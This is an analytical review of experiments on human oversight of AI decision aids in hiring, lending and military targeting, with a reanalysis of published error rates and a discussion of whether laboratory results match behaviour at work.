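Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. This is correct when the comparison is with deciders who had no AI, because the AI's grades shifted choices toward the candidates it preferred. Oversight looks better when the comparison is with the AI deciding alone. Suppose the generic AI preferred the man in 80 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and deciders followed it 55% of the time. They would choose 53 men, while the AI alone would choose 80. They would remove most of the discrimination, but only by making little use of the AI, and choosing at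 random would remove all of it. Making so little use of the AI also reduced accuracy, as the table above shows.

It is less clear why deciders departed from the grades. The 2024 paper describes their behaviour as algorithm aversion and concludes that they overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of candidate they preferred. The Commission's first public summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), likewise reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with discriminatory preferences. The data support the claim that overseers ignored the advice better than the claim that they did so in line with those preferences. Deciders' stated preferences did influence whom they chose, but no more strongly with AI than without it. People who paid little attention to the grades and chose as they would have anyway would produce the same pattern without intending to override the AI.

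That result did remove one worry about fair AI, which is that accurate and unbiased advice could in theory help a prejudiced manager to discriminate. Such a manager might hire a man over a slightly better woman, but not over a much better one. With an accurate estimate, the manager sees that the woman is only slightly better and hires the man. Without it, the manager might overestimate her lead and hire her. If this had happened in the experiment, preferences would have affected decisions more among deciders who had the fair AI, but they did not.

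Perhaps the most troubling result for Article 14 is that the deciders rated the generic AI as just as fair as the fair one, even though the researchers had explained that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Deciders who reported relying on the AI were also no more likely than others to follow it. A regulator should therefore not expect to learn whether overseers notice a system's bias, or defer to the system, by asking them.

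### What the professionals said

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards, nine of them Italian, and held workshops with seven. They were volunteers and too few to represent either profession, but they raised issues the experiment had left out.

Several participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one participant said. Others wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also wanted feedback on whether earlier decisions had turned out well, because without it they could not tell whether they or the AI had the better judgment.

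Participants also believed that they were better than AI at weighing individual circumstances and qualities that are hard to measure. They had little chance to show this in the experiment, because they never met an applicant or read a file. HR staff questioned whether income was relevant, and lenders questioned whether education was. Participants also doubted that an AI could grade an interview.

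### How far it tests Article 14

The experiment has unusual strengths as a test of professional judgment. The decision-makers worked in the relevant fields, 44% of them for more than five years, and their choices had real consequences for themselves and the applicants. The researchers also preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a predicted result.

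The experiment also gave deciders much of what Article 14 requires a provider to make possible. They had an explanation of the system, a breakdown of each grade, a warning about discrimination and the freedom to disregard the output. The researchers excluded about a third of the people who started the survey for failing questions about how the experiment worked, so those who remained were probably more attentive than average. If information and the power to override were enough for good oversight, the deciders in this experiment should have shown it.

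However, these people were asked to choose applicants, not to oversee an AI. Article 26 calls for trained overseers, but the deciders had no training in spotting discrimination and no duty to prevent it, and their pay gave them a reason to tolerate it. An HR decider who always followed the generic AI would have earned about 62 cents more than one who always followed the fair AI. The deciders also had no employer to set a policy or hold them responsible. The interviews suggest that having an employer matters a great deal, but not whether it would reduce or increase discrimination, since a company might tell its staff to put either fairness or profit first.

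The experiment's format probably understates what a person can add. A loan officer who doubts a score can ask for another document, call the applicant, refuse both applicants or report a fault in the software. Deciders could only choose A or B, based on six characteristics in broad categories. They also never learned how an applicant had performed, so they could not discover over the 12 pairs that the grades were worth following. Their failure to beat random choice is therefore weak evidence of how a lender with a full file and years of repayment records would do.

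Deciders relied equally on both AIs, but they hardly relied on either, so there was little room for a difference to appear. People who follow their software most of the time might still follow it less after a warning about discrimination. The equal fairness ratings do not have this weakness, so they are better evidence that deciders did not take in the warning.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's later summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who were given an explanation and a warning and could choose freely. It did not test whether trained overseers with a clear duty would do better.

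### An experiment in which people followed the AI

Two years later, an American experiment found almost the opposite behaviour. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 US residents. The researchers recruited them online and paid each a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes.

Participants screened résumés for one of 16 occupations, ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and then chose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships of student and cultural groups indicated that two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four were men with about equally good work histories. The fifth résumé described experience in a different occupation, to check whether participants were paying attention.

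The first round had no AI. In the other three, participants saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one side of the comparison and neither from the other. Participants did not know the study was about racial bias, because the researchers told them only that it compared human and AI recommendations and checked whether AI made decisions more efficient.

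Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. For high-status jobs, they picked more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the severely biased AI favoured White candidates and fell to 9% when it favoured non-White candidates. The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates for these jobs in 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

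The 90% figure is easy to misread because even someone who followed the AI completely still interviewed one candidate from the group it had rejected. Wilson and colleagues discarded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice consisted of two people from one group and one from the other. Disfavoured candidates were therefore at a large disadvantage, with about a 55% chance of an interview compared with about 95% for favoured candidates. Without AI, each had roughly a 75% chance.

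The discarded rounds made up 15% of the total. In a real company, those careless choices would have counted. The researchers also dropped several hundred more rounds because of an error in how often the AI recommended candidates in the neutral and moderate conditions.

Disliking the AI gave participants limited protection from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor still shifted their choices substantially towards them when it strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Those who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched American racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious and so easier to resist. They also cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates,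 in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias.

Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. They chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often than participants who took the test afterwards. But the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, and test scores did not predict participants' choices, so the evidence for this kind of training is weak.

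### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is that the American participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so no choice was clearly wrong and a recommendation made it easy to pick one. The European deciders had views about age, education and income, and their applicants differed in all three. The researchers had also just asked the deciders to state those views and shown them a summary, which may have encouraged them to choose accordingly.

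Time probably mattered too. A recommendation saves some reading when people have four minutes for five résumés, but a table with six short entries takes only seconds to compare. The AI in the American study also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so participants who noticed that had some reason to trust it, while the European deciders saw no evidence that the grades predicted anything.

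Only the European researchers warned people that an AI might discriminate. The warning may have had some effect, but it cannot account for the general lack of interest in the grades, because their deciders made just as little use of the fair AI, which came with a reassurance.

Professional experience doesn't obviously explain the gap either. HR and banking staff may trust their own judgment more than people recruited online do, but hiring experience made no detectable difference among the American participants. Payment by results should, if anything, have made the Europeans more willing to take good advice, provided they recognised it as good.

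Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so all of this is conjecture. A better test would give the same recruiters the same résumés and AI, and vary at random whether the candidates are equally qualified, whether there is a time limit and whether the recruiters know about the bias. It should also include a group with training and an explicit duty to prevent discrimination, which both experiments lacked.

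Biased recommendations shifted choices in both experiments, despite the difference in reliance. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, including fairness. Participants did not reliably achieve this in either experiment by judging the recommendations on their merits.

Discrimination seldom shows in a single case. Choosing one White candidate over an equally good Black candidate is not an error that a reviewer could point to. It becomes evidence of bias only when it happens repeatedly, and a recruiter who sees a few files at a time may never notice. The detection rate is therefore hard to apply. An employer can more easily find this kind of bias by comparing how often the software recommends each group, and how often recruiters then select them, over hundreds of decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier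 add that it is unclear whether the deployer's overseer must accept the provider's idea of fairness. An overseer who thought the European "fair" models were still unfair because they used income might override them for a good reason and look biased to anyone using the provider's definition.

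## Survey experiments with cadets and soldiers

The commanders and operators covered by Directive 3000.09 may have only seconds to judge a target, and their mistakes can kill people. A common fear is that this pressure will lead them to approve whatever the software proposes. Researchers have tested this with members of the public, officer cadets and military personnel, who identified aircraft, approved strikes or decided whether to shoot. Most participants did not simply defer to the AI. It is harder to say whether they judged well, because one study had no right answers and another's published error rates need recalculating.

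### One round of the aircraft task

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback.

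Ten rounds followed, and each went like this:

1. The participant saw a partly obscured aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it as friendly or enemy.
2. A "team member" recommended an answer. Chance determined whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the participant read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
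3. The participant either kept the first answer or switched.

Whether the recommendation was right was also random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The first five rounds were easier. In the other five, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice by looking.

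Participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's output, whereas a caseworker or targeting officer usually sees the output first. People who have already made up their minds are probably harder to mislead, so the task may understate automation bias in ordinary use.

### Switching among the public

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know who switched, so they combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted probability of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little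 knowledge rely on it too much, and the well informed strike a balance.

But Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much. Taking advice may be sensible for someone who has only guessed, and many participants must have been guessing. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Those who got none right later switched answers in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five.

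The appendix has a more useful measure. Of the switches people made after the advice contradicted them, it gives the share that replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Someone who guessed, and switched regardless of whether the advice was good, would score about 50%. Knowing about AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to learn about AI, and those who know a lot about it may differ in other ways.

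Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, but suggested that future studies test people who work in national security.

### Cadets compared with civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) took up that suggestion in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny bonus in their course marks. The comparison group was the 702 participants in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

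To measure accuracy, the researchers used the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI. They coded it as automation bias when participants followed wrong advice and as algorithm aversion when they rejected correct advice. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Algorithm aversion was much more common, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but just as reluctant to accept good advice. They had expected the cadets to be less reluctant to accept it, and suggested that the two problems may need different remedies.

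### Recalculating the error rates

A bias rate should be a share of the rounds with wrong advice, because people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. The published percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds had an AI adviser, so roughly 519 easier rounds should have had one. The published total is 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, compared with a published total of 1,592.

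If half the advice was wrong, as expected when chance decides whether it is right, the bias rates become 7.8% for cadets and 18.0% for civilians. The paper's own regression, which used only easier rounds with wrong AI advice, supports this, with predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Coded as automation bias | 20 | 143 |
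| Share of all these rounds (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Rate predicted by the paper's regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these rounds (published) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of rounds with right advice, if half was right | 88.8% | 90.2% |

The last row is a bigger problem because, taken literally, it means both groups rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. That is hard to believe of the cadets, who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and so would often have reached the same answer before seeing the advice.

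The likely explanation is that the paper defines "following" a recommendation as switching one's answer to match it. A cadet who called an aircraft friendly, and kept that answer after the AI agreed, had not switched. The researchers appear to have counted that cadet as rejecting correct advice, and therefore as averse to algorithms.

This is an inference from the published counts, and one passage in the paper suggests otherwise, because it describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. The totals could also match that description if they included contradicted answers from both the easier and harder rounds. But the paper limits this analysis to the easier rounds, where contradictions alone would give only about half the published totals. That reading would also mean that at least 44% of the cadets' first answers were wrong, compared with 23% in practice.

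The sample screen in the appendix confirms that advice could agree with a participant's first answer. On it, a human analyst identifies an aircraft as friendly, and a reminder below shows that the participant had already answered "friendly". In a second version of the regression, also in the appendix, cadets were 10.5 percentage points less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice, compared with 10.2 points in the recalculation.

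The number of times cadets really rejected good advice depends on how often their first answers were right. If 77% were right, as in practice, cadets would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 rounds with right advice, leaving 59 in which they could reject it. Subtracting about 29 switches to the right answer would leave 30 real rejections instead of 229. If 85% of first answers were right, there would be about ten. A slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would also change these numbers, so the true rate of algorithm aversion can't be recovered from the totals.

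The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians still holds, and the gap in percentage points doubles. The findings about algorithm aversion no longer hold. The nearly equal rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are not evidence that the two groups were equally averse, because cadets' first answers were probably right more often, so more of their "rejections" would have been agreement. For the same reason, the claim that aversion was far more common than bias is no longer supported.

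### How many errors the cadets would have caught

Some cadets had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. They had no reason to switch their answers, yet they were coded as having correctly rejected the advice. An 8% bias rate therefore doesn't mean that cadets caught the other 92% of wrong recommendations.

If 77% of their first answers were right, cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice and abandoned it in 20. They would have ended with the right answer in about 69% of these rounds, which is the closest figure here to a detection rate. The errors would be 59 aircraft that the cadets had misidentified themselves and 20 on which they switched to a wrong answer after the AI's advice. On these assumptions, better training in recognising aircraft could prevent more errors than better training in rejecting wrong AI advice.

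The experiment can't show whether people improve on a useful AI, because its AI was right only about half the time. Cadets who could identify 77% of aircraft would have done best to ignore it, so a cadet who never switched to the AI's answer would not have been algorithm-averse in the usual sense. Participants did not know how poor the advice was, though, and some had read that the system had been extensively tested.

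Real systems are usually much more accurate, which may make their errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An overseer who sees one wrong output in a hundred could therefore do worse than these cadets, who saw one in every two.

### Whether training made the difference

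The experiment compared people who had chosen and entered a military academy with people who had not. It did not train anyone, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference between the groups. Defense One (2026) nevertheless reported the study as good news that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI.

The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy, 72% were men, and 59% studied science or engineering. The civilians came from nine countries, 43% were men, and 36% had a scientific or technical education. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were better at the task too. The civilians got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, which gave many of them little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

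The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the regression adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. That counts against some of these explanations, but scores on five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, and the adjustment cannot remove differences that the survey did not measure. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some cadets to a course on the limits of AI before the experiment.

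The cadets paid more attention than the civilians did to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it was extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing, while the civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. In the experiment, the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded trust, which it would be in an army whose test reports were reliable. Article 14 of the AI Act also relies on overseers understanding a system's capacities and limits, and much of what they know will come from the provider.

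The researchers also point out that the task covers only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, such as when an operator never looks at an approaching aircraft because the software has not flagged it. Participants had to judge every aircraft, so they could not overlook one for this reason. Kahn and colleagues add that their measure of algorithm aversion cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answer.

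### A replica of a targeting system

Cadets are still students, and deciding whether an aircraft is friendly is simpler than deciding whether to attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to testing the decision to attack. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

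Participants decided whether to approve proposed strikes. The intelligence came from either an AI system or human analysts, and the scenarios differed in how much harm to civilians the strike was likely to cause. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a central question was whether people would defer more to intelligence from an AI because it seemed objective.

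Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

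The result is a useful correction to legal writing that assumes people will rubber-stamp an AI's proposals. It also resembles the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, in which professionals made little use of an AI's grades. But the soldiers were reluctant only in comparison with how they treated proposals from human analysts. If officers approved 90% of strikes proposed by an AI and 95% of those proposed by human analysts, they would count as averse to the AI by this measure despite approving most of its proposals. Ruling out automation bias would require knowing how many of the approved targets were wrong.

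### Whether approving fewer strikes is better

The proposed strikes had no correct answers, so the decisions could not be marked right or wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed strikes would hit the wrong person, and officers approve 80 when the intelligence comes from people but only 70 when it comes from an AI. The ten extra refusals could all have prevented unlawful or mistaken attacks, or they could all have blocked strikes on legitimate targets and caught no additional errors, and the approval rates would be the same in both cases.

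The extra caution is arguably good judgment. Human analysts can explain how they know something and how sure they are, while an unexplained recommendation from software gives an officer little basis for judging it. It is also reasonable to want stronger evidence when more civilians may die, because a mistaken strike would do more harm. The officers' reluctance disappeared once they had detailed information to examine, which fits this interpretation.

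But the danger to civilians does not depend on who supplied the intelligence. If the AI is at least as accurate as the analysts, officers who trust the analysts more will approve more mistaken strikes on human advice. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS *Vincennes*'s destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case in which people rejected a machine's correct identification.

The effect of the detailed information is equally ambiguous. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features, which show the basis for a recommendation, reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. For oversight, it matters most whether officers given an explanation reject more of the wrong targets. An explanation that made them readier to approve right and wrong targets alike would also close the gap between AI and human intelligence.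 Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations encouraged misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, only the second experiment included the source data. If so, the effect of the explanation comes from comparing two separate experiments, and differences between their participants or scenarios could account for some of it.

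The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. This is informative even without correct answers, because how vengeful an officer feels has no bearing on whether a target is lawful. If that feeling changes the decision, the officer is not judging on the evidence alone. Researchers could also include some targets whose source data plainly contradict the identification, and check whether participants approve fewer strikes on them.

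Reluctance to approve individual strikes also does not guarantee less harm overall. Shereshevsky compares an intelligence process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Officers who approved only one in ten of the AI's targets would still authorise over 1,800 strikes a year. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and it is unclear whether an army without such software would find other ways to attack as widely. The experiment held the number of decisions fixed, so it could not detect such an effect.

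### Trainees at a simulated gun

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024, funded by the Australian Army Research Scheme. The experiment had defined correct answers, and it measured something closer to real behaviour because the researchers recorded whether the trainees fired instead of asking what they would do.

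Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long and filmed with actors, in which an unknown person appeared. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to fire. They could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

In one set of clips the person carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had on-screen labels like those produced by object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong. The researchers counted shooting as correct when the person posed a genuine threat under the rules of engagement and the law of war, and holding fire as correct when they did not.

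Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of decisions. The object the person was carrying mattered far more. In the first set of clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the person had a camera instead of a rifle.

If the model is a standard logistic one, the published estimates suggest that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only 29% of the time when it was a camera, meaning they shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten. These figures are for the higher-resolution clips, with other features at their average. An accurate label could therefore have helped a lot, and it is troubling that no improvement showed up.

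But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the same clips, the estimated effect of right labels is zero, with a margin of error of about 0.4 on the model's scale. Even if right labels had raised the share of correct decisions about people with cameras from 29% to about 38%, the effect would not have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The estimates for the second set of clips are even less precise, and the labels had little to correct there because trainees made few mistakes.

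Dobos and colleagues suggest that their briefing may have influenced the result, because they told participants that labels could be wrong. Some trainees may have responded by ignoring all the labels, including the correct ones. Article 14's awareness requirement could have the same effect. Since everyone received the briefing, the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it.

The researchers' other explanation is that people trust their own eyes over information from an unfamiliar machine. The trainees could see the person on the screen and may have thought they did not need a label. An officer reviewing a target that software has identified from phone records and surveillance data does not have that direct view, so the trainees' indifference to labels is a poor guide to how that officer would behave. Dobos and colleagues caution against concluding that AI labels would have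 no effect in real combat, and they call for tests in more complex and stressful simulations, where the right decision is less obvious.

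## Whether people act at work as they do in studies

None of the experiments on hiring, lending and targeting observed people doing their ordinary jobs. To test whether such results carry over, researchers have compared what people do in studies with what they do when the same kind of decision is real, for citizenship votes, everyday behaviour and the reading of mammograms. The studies usually got the direction of an effect right, but they were much less reliable about how often people do something. Whether overseers remove more errors than they add depends on those frequencies.

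### Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and integration, and accepted or rejected the applicant by secret ballot. Because researchers know what the leaflets contained, they can estimate how much each characteristic influenced the votes.

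Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, checked survey answers against these votes. In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens chosen at random from the same municipalities, and analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Each respondent saw ten screens of invented applicants in one of five formats. Some read a paragraph about one or two applicants, and others saw the same facts in a table. One group had to choose between two applicants instead of judging each separately. The researchers later gave this format to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

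The table shows how far each format's estimates of the influence of a characteristic were from its influence in the real votes.

| Format | Average gap (percentage points) | Largest gap (percentage points) | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
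| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | – |
| The same, with students and university staff | 7 | 28 | – |

In the real votes, the rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey format reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single-paragraph format was the most like the real leaflet, but it showed no clear penalty for any nationality.

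Hainmueller and colleagues think the main reason is effort. People who saw two applicants spent about 60% more time on the task, and fewer of them accepted everyone. Low effort is a particular problem for studies of oversight, because a bored respondent who clicks "approve" on every screen gives the same answers as an overseer who trusts the machine too much.

The university sample's answers showed no penalty for applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia, although that penalty was the strongest pattern in the real votes. Experiments that use students or online recruits in place of working overseers could similarly miss important patterns in how overseers behave at work.

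Even the best format got the overall level wrong, predicting that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected when 37% were. An error like this could reverse a conclusion about oversight. Suppose a survey put overseers' false override rate at 2%, and this was too low by the same factor of about 1.8, so that the real rate was 3.5%. If the system errs 5% of the time and overseers catch 40% of its errors, oversight adds more errors than it removes once the false override rate exceeds 2.1%. The survey would therefore suggest that oversight reduced errors when it actually increased them. If the survey understated the detection rate by the same factor, the two mistakes would cancel out, but there is no reason to count on that.

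### Direction and size

A larger and more recent test had a similar result. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared hypothetical scenarios with five field studies of nudges, which are small changes intended to steer behaviour without restricting people's choices. The researchers wrote four styles of scenario for each study and ran 20 experiments with 16,114 participants in total. The scenarios nearly always gave the right direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size varied so widely that the researchers consider them unreliable for cost-benefit analysis, which a public authority needs when deciding how many reviewers to employ.

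Neither of these tests involved advice from software. In a 2024 working paper, Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund compared hypothetical questions about algorithms with real judgments. People used algorithmic advice more consistently when they made real judgments. Himmelstein and Budescu had found in 2023 that people's stated preference for human advice does not predict which advice they use.

If this holds for overseers, surveys exaggerate how sceptical of AI people are. The Israeli military personnel who approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI might be less reluctant to approve such strikes in a real headquarters. That is a guess, since the experiment did not compare their answers with decisions they made on duty.

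### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer do a job similar to an overseer's, looking for a rare fault in a long series of mostly normal cases. They also leave records, so researchers can test them later on the same images.

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists performed in the clinic and in the laboratory. On average, they performed significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) reports that an earlier comparison of 27 radiologists also found better performance in routine practice. On this evidence, laboratory studies underestimate how well people perform at work.

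In *Screening Mammography*, by Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), ten Australian readers each reread about 200 mammograms they had reported in the clinic. Unlike in the earlier studies, they tended to catch more cancers in the test than in the clinic, although the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies put radiologists at a disadvantage in the laboratory. Radiologists in one study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic, and those in the other had extra ultrasound and magnified images only there.

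But their own method made readers likely to score higher in the test than in the clinic. They tried to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical score at about 50%. People who look again at cases chosen partly because they got them wrong will usually do better the second time, whether they are in a clinic or taking a test.

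More usefully, Soh and colleagues compared readers' ratings in the test with their clinical ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two agreed at 0.72 to 0.73, not much lower than the 0.77 for a second group who took the same test twice. Agreement between test and clinical ratings fell to 0.69 when the test left out women's earlier mammograms.

A test can still be a poor way to tell which individuals are good at their jobs. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the test scores of 83 American radiologists with their clinical records. When the test sets had 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, among about 110 cases, the correlation was 0.46 for catching cases that needed follow-up and 0.24 for correctly clearing the others. When the set had 30 cancers, both correlations were close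 to zero.

The averages in the same study also show that a difference in cases can be mistaken for a difference in setting. The radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cases needing recall that they caught, was 87% in the clinic and 69% on the tests, but the test images were harder and the two scores used different definitions of a correct recall. When Miglioretti and colleagues compared clinical and test readings of the same images, sensitivity was practically identical, at 73 to 83% in the clinic and 72 to 83% in the tests. The radiologists who did the clinical readings were mostly different from those who took the tests, so this compares settings rather than individuals.

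### When errors are rare

Only about seven in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, but cancers made up 14% or 27% of the cases in the tests that Miglioretti and colleagues used. In studies of AI oversight, too, people see more errors than they would at work, sometimes far more. The West Point cadets received wrong advice about half the time.

This matters because people seem to search less well for things they seldom find. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rare. The evidence from medicine is thinner and more mixed. Boone and colleagues screened 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that varied how common disease was. In one, six radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs, and their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share of patients with clots rose from 20% to 60%. In another,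 14 readers of chest X-rays showed no significant change as the share of abnormal images rose from 2% to 28%. A later analysis found that readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rare, which suggests that rarity does not simply make people doubtful.

Even a 2% error rate is high for some systems, and one session may be too short for people to notice how rarely they find an error. It is therefore unclear how far the detection rate falls at work. But when errors are more common in a study than at work, oversight looks better than it is, even if overseers behave the same way in both.

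In a study where 10% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, overseers who catch 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly reject 4% of right ones would cut the number of errors from 1,000 to 560. If they worked at the same rates on 10,000 outputs from a system that errs 1% of the time, they would raise the number from 100 to 416. Overseers who rarely see an error may also become more reluctant to override, which would reduce both their detection and their false overrides. If detection dropped to 50% and false overrides to 0.5%, about 100 errors would remain, the same as with no overseer.

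### Months of work, caseloads and managers

A twenty-minute experiment observes people while they are fresh and the software is new to them. Their attention may fade over months of almost entirely correct outputs, in which case the experiment overstates how well oversight works. But they may also learn which kinds of case the software gets wrong, which would make the experiment understate it. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, followed people's use of algorithms over time outside the laboratory because most earlier studies had covered a single occasion. People's trust can also drop suddenly. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed them.

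Studies probably make oversight look better than it is at work, because participants have no caseload. Jovchevski and colleagues list workload and time limits among the factors that influence automation bias, though they add that the bias also occurs when people have only one task. But busy conditions do not always make people perform worse. When five radiologists in one of the studies reviewed by Boone and colleagues switched to reading mammograms in intensive batches, the share of women they called back fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, with no significant change in cancers found. Because cancer is so rare, the study could easily have missed a moderate fall in detection.

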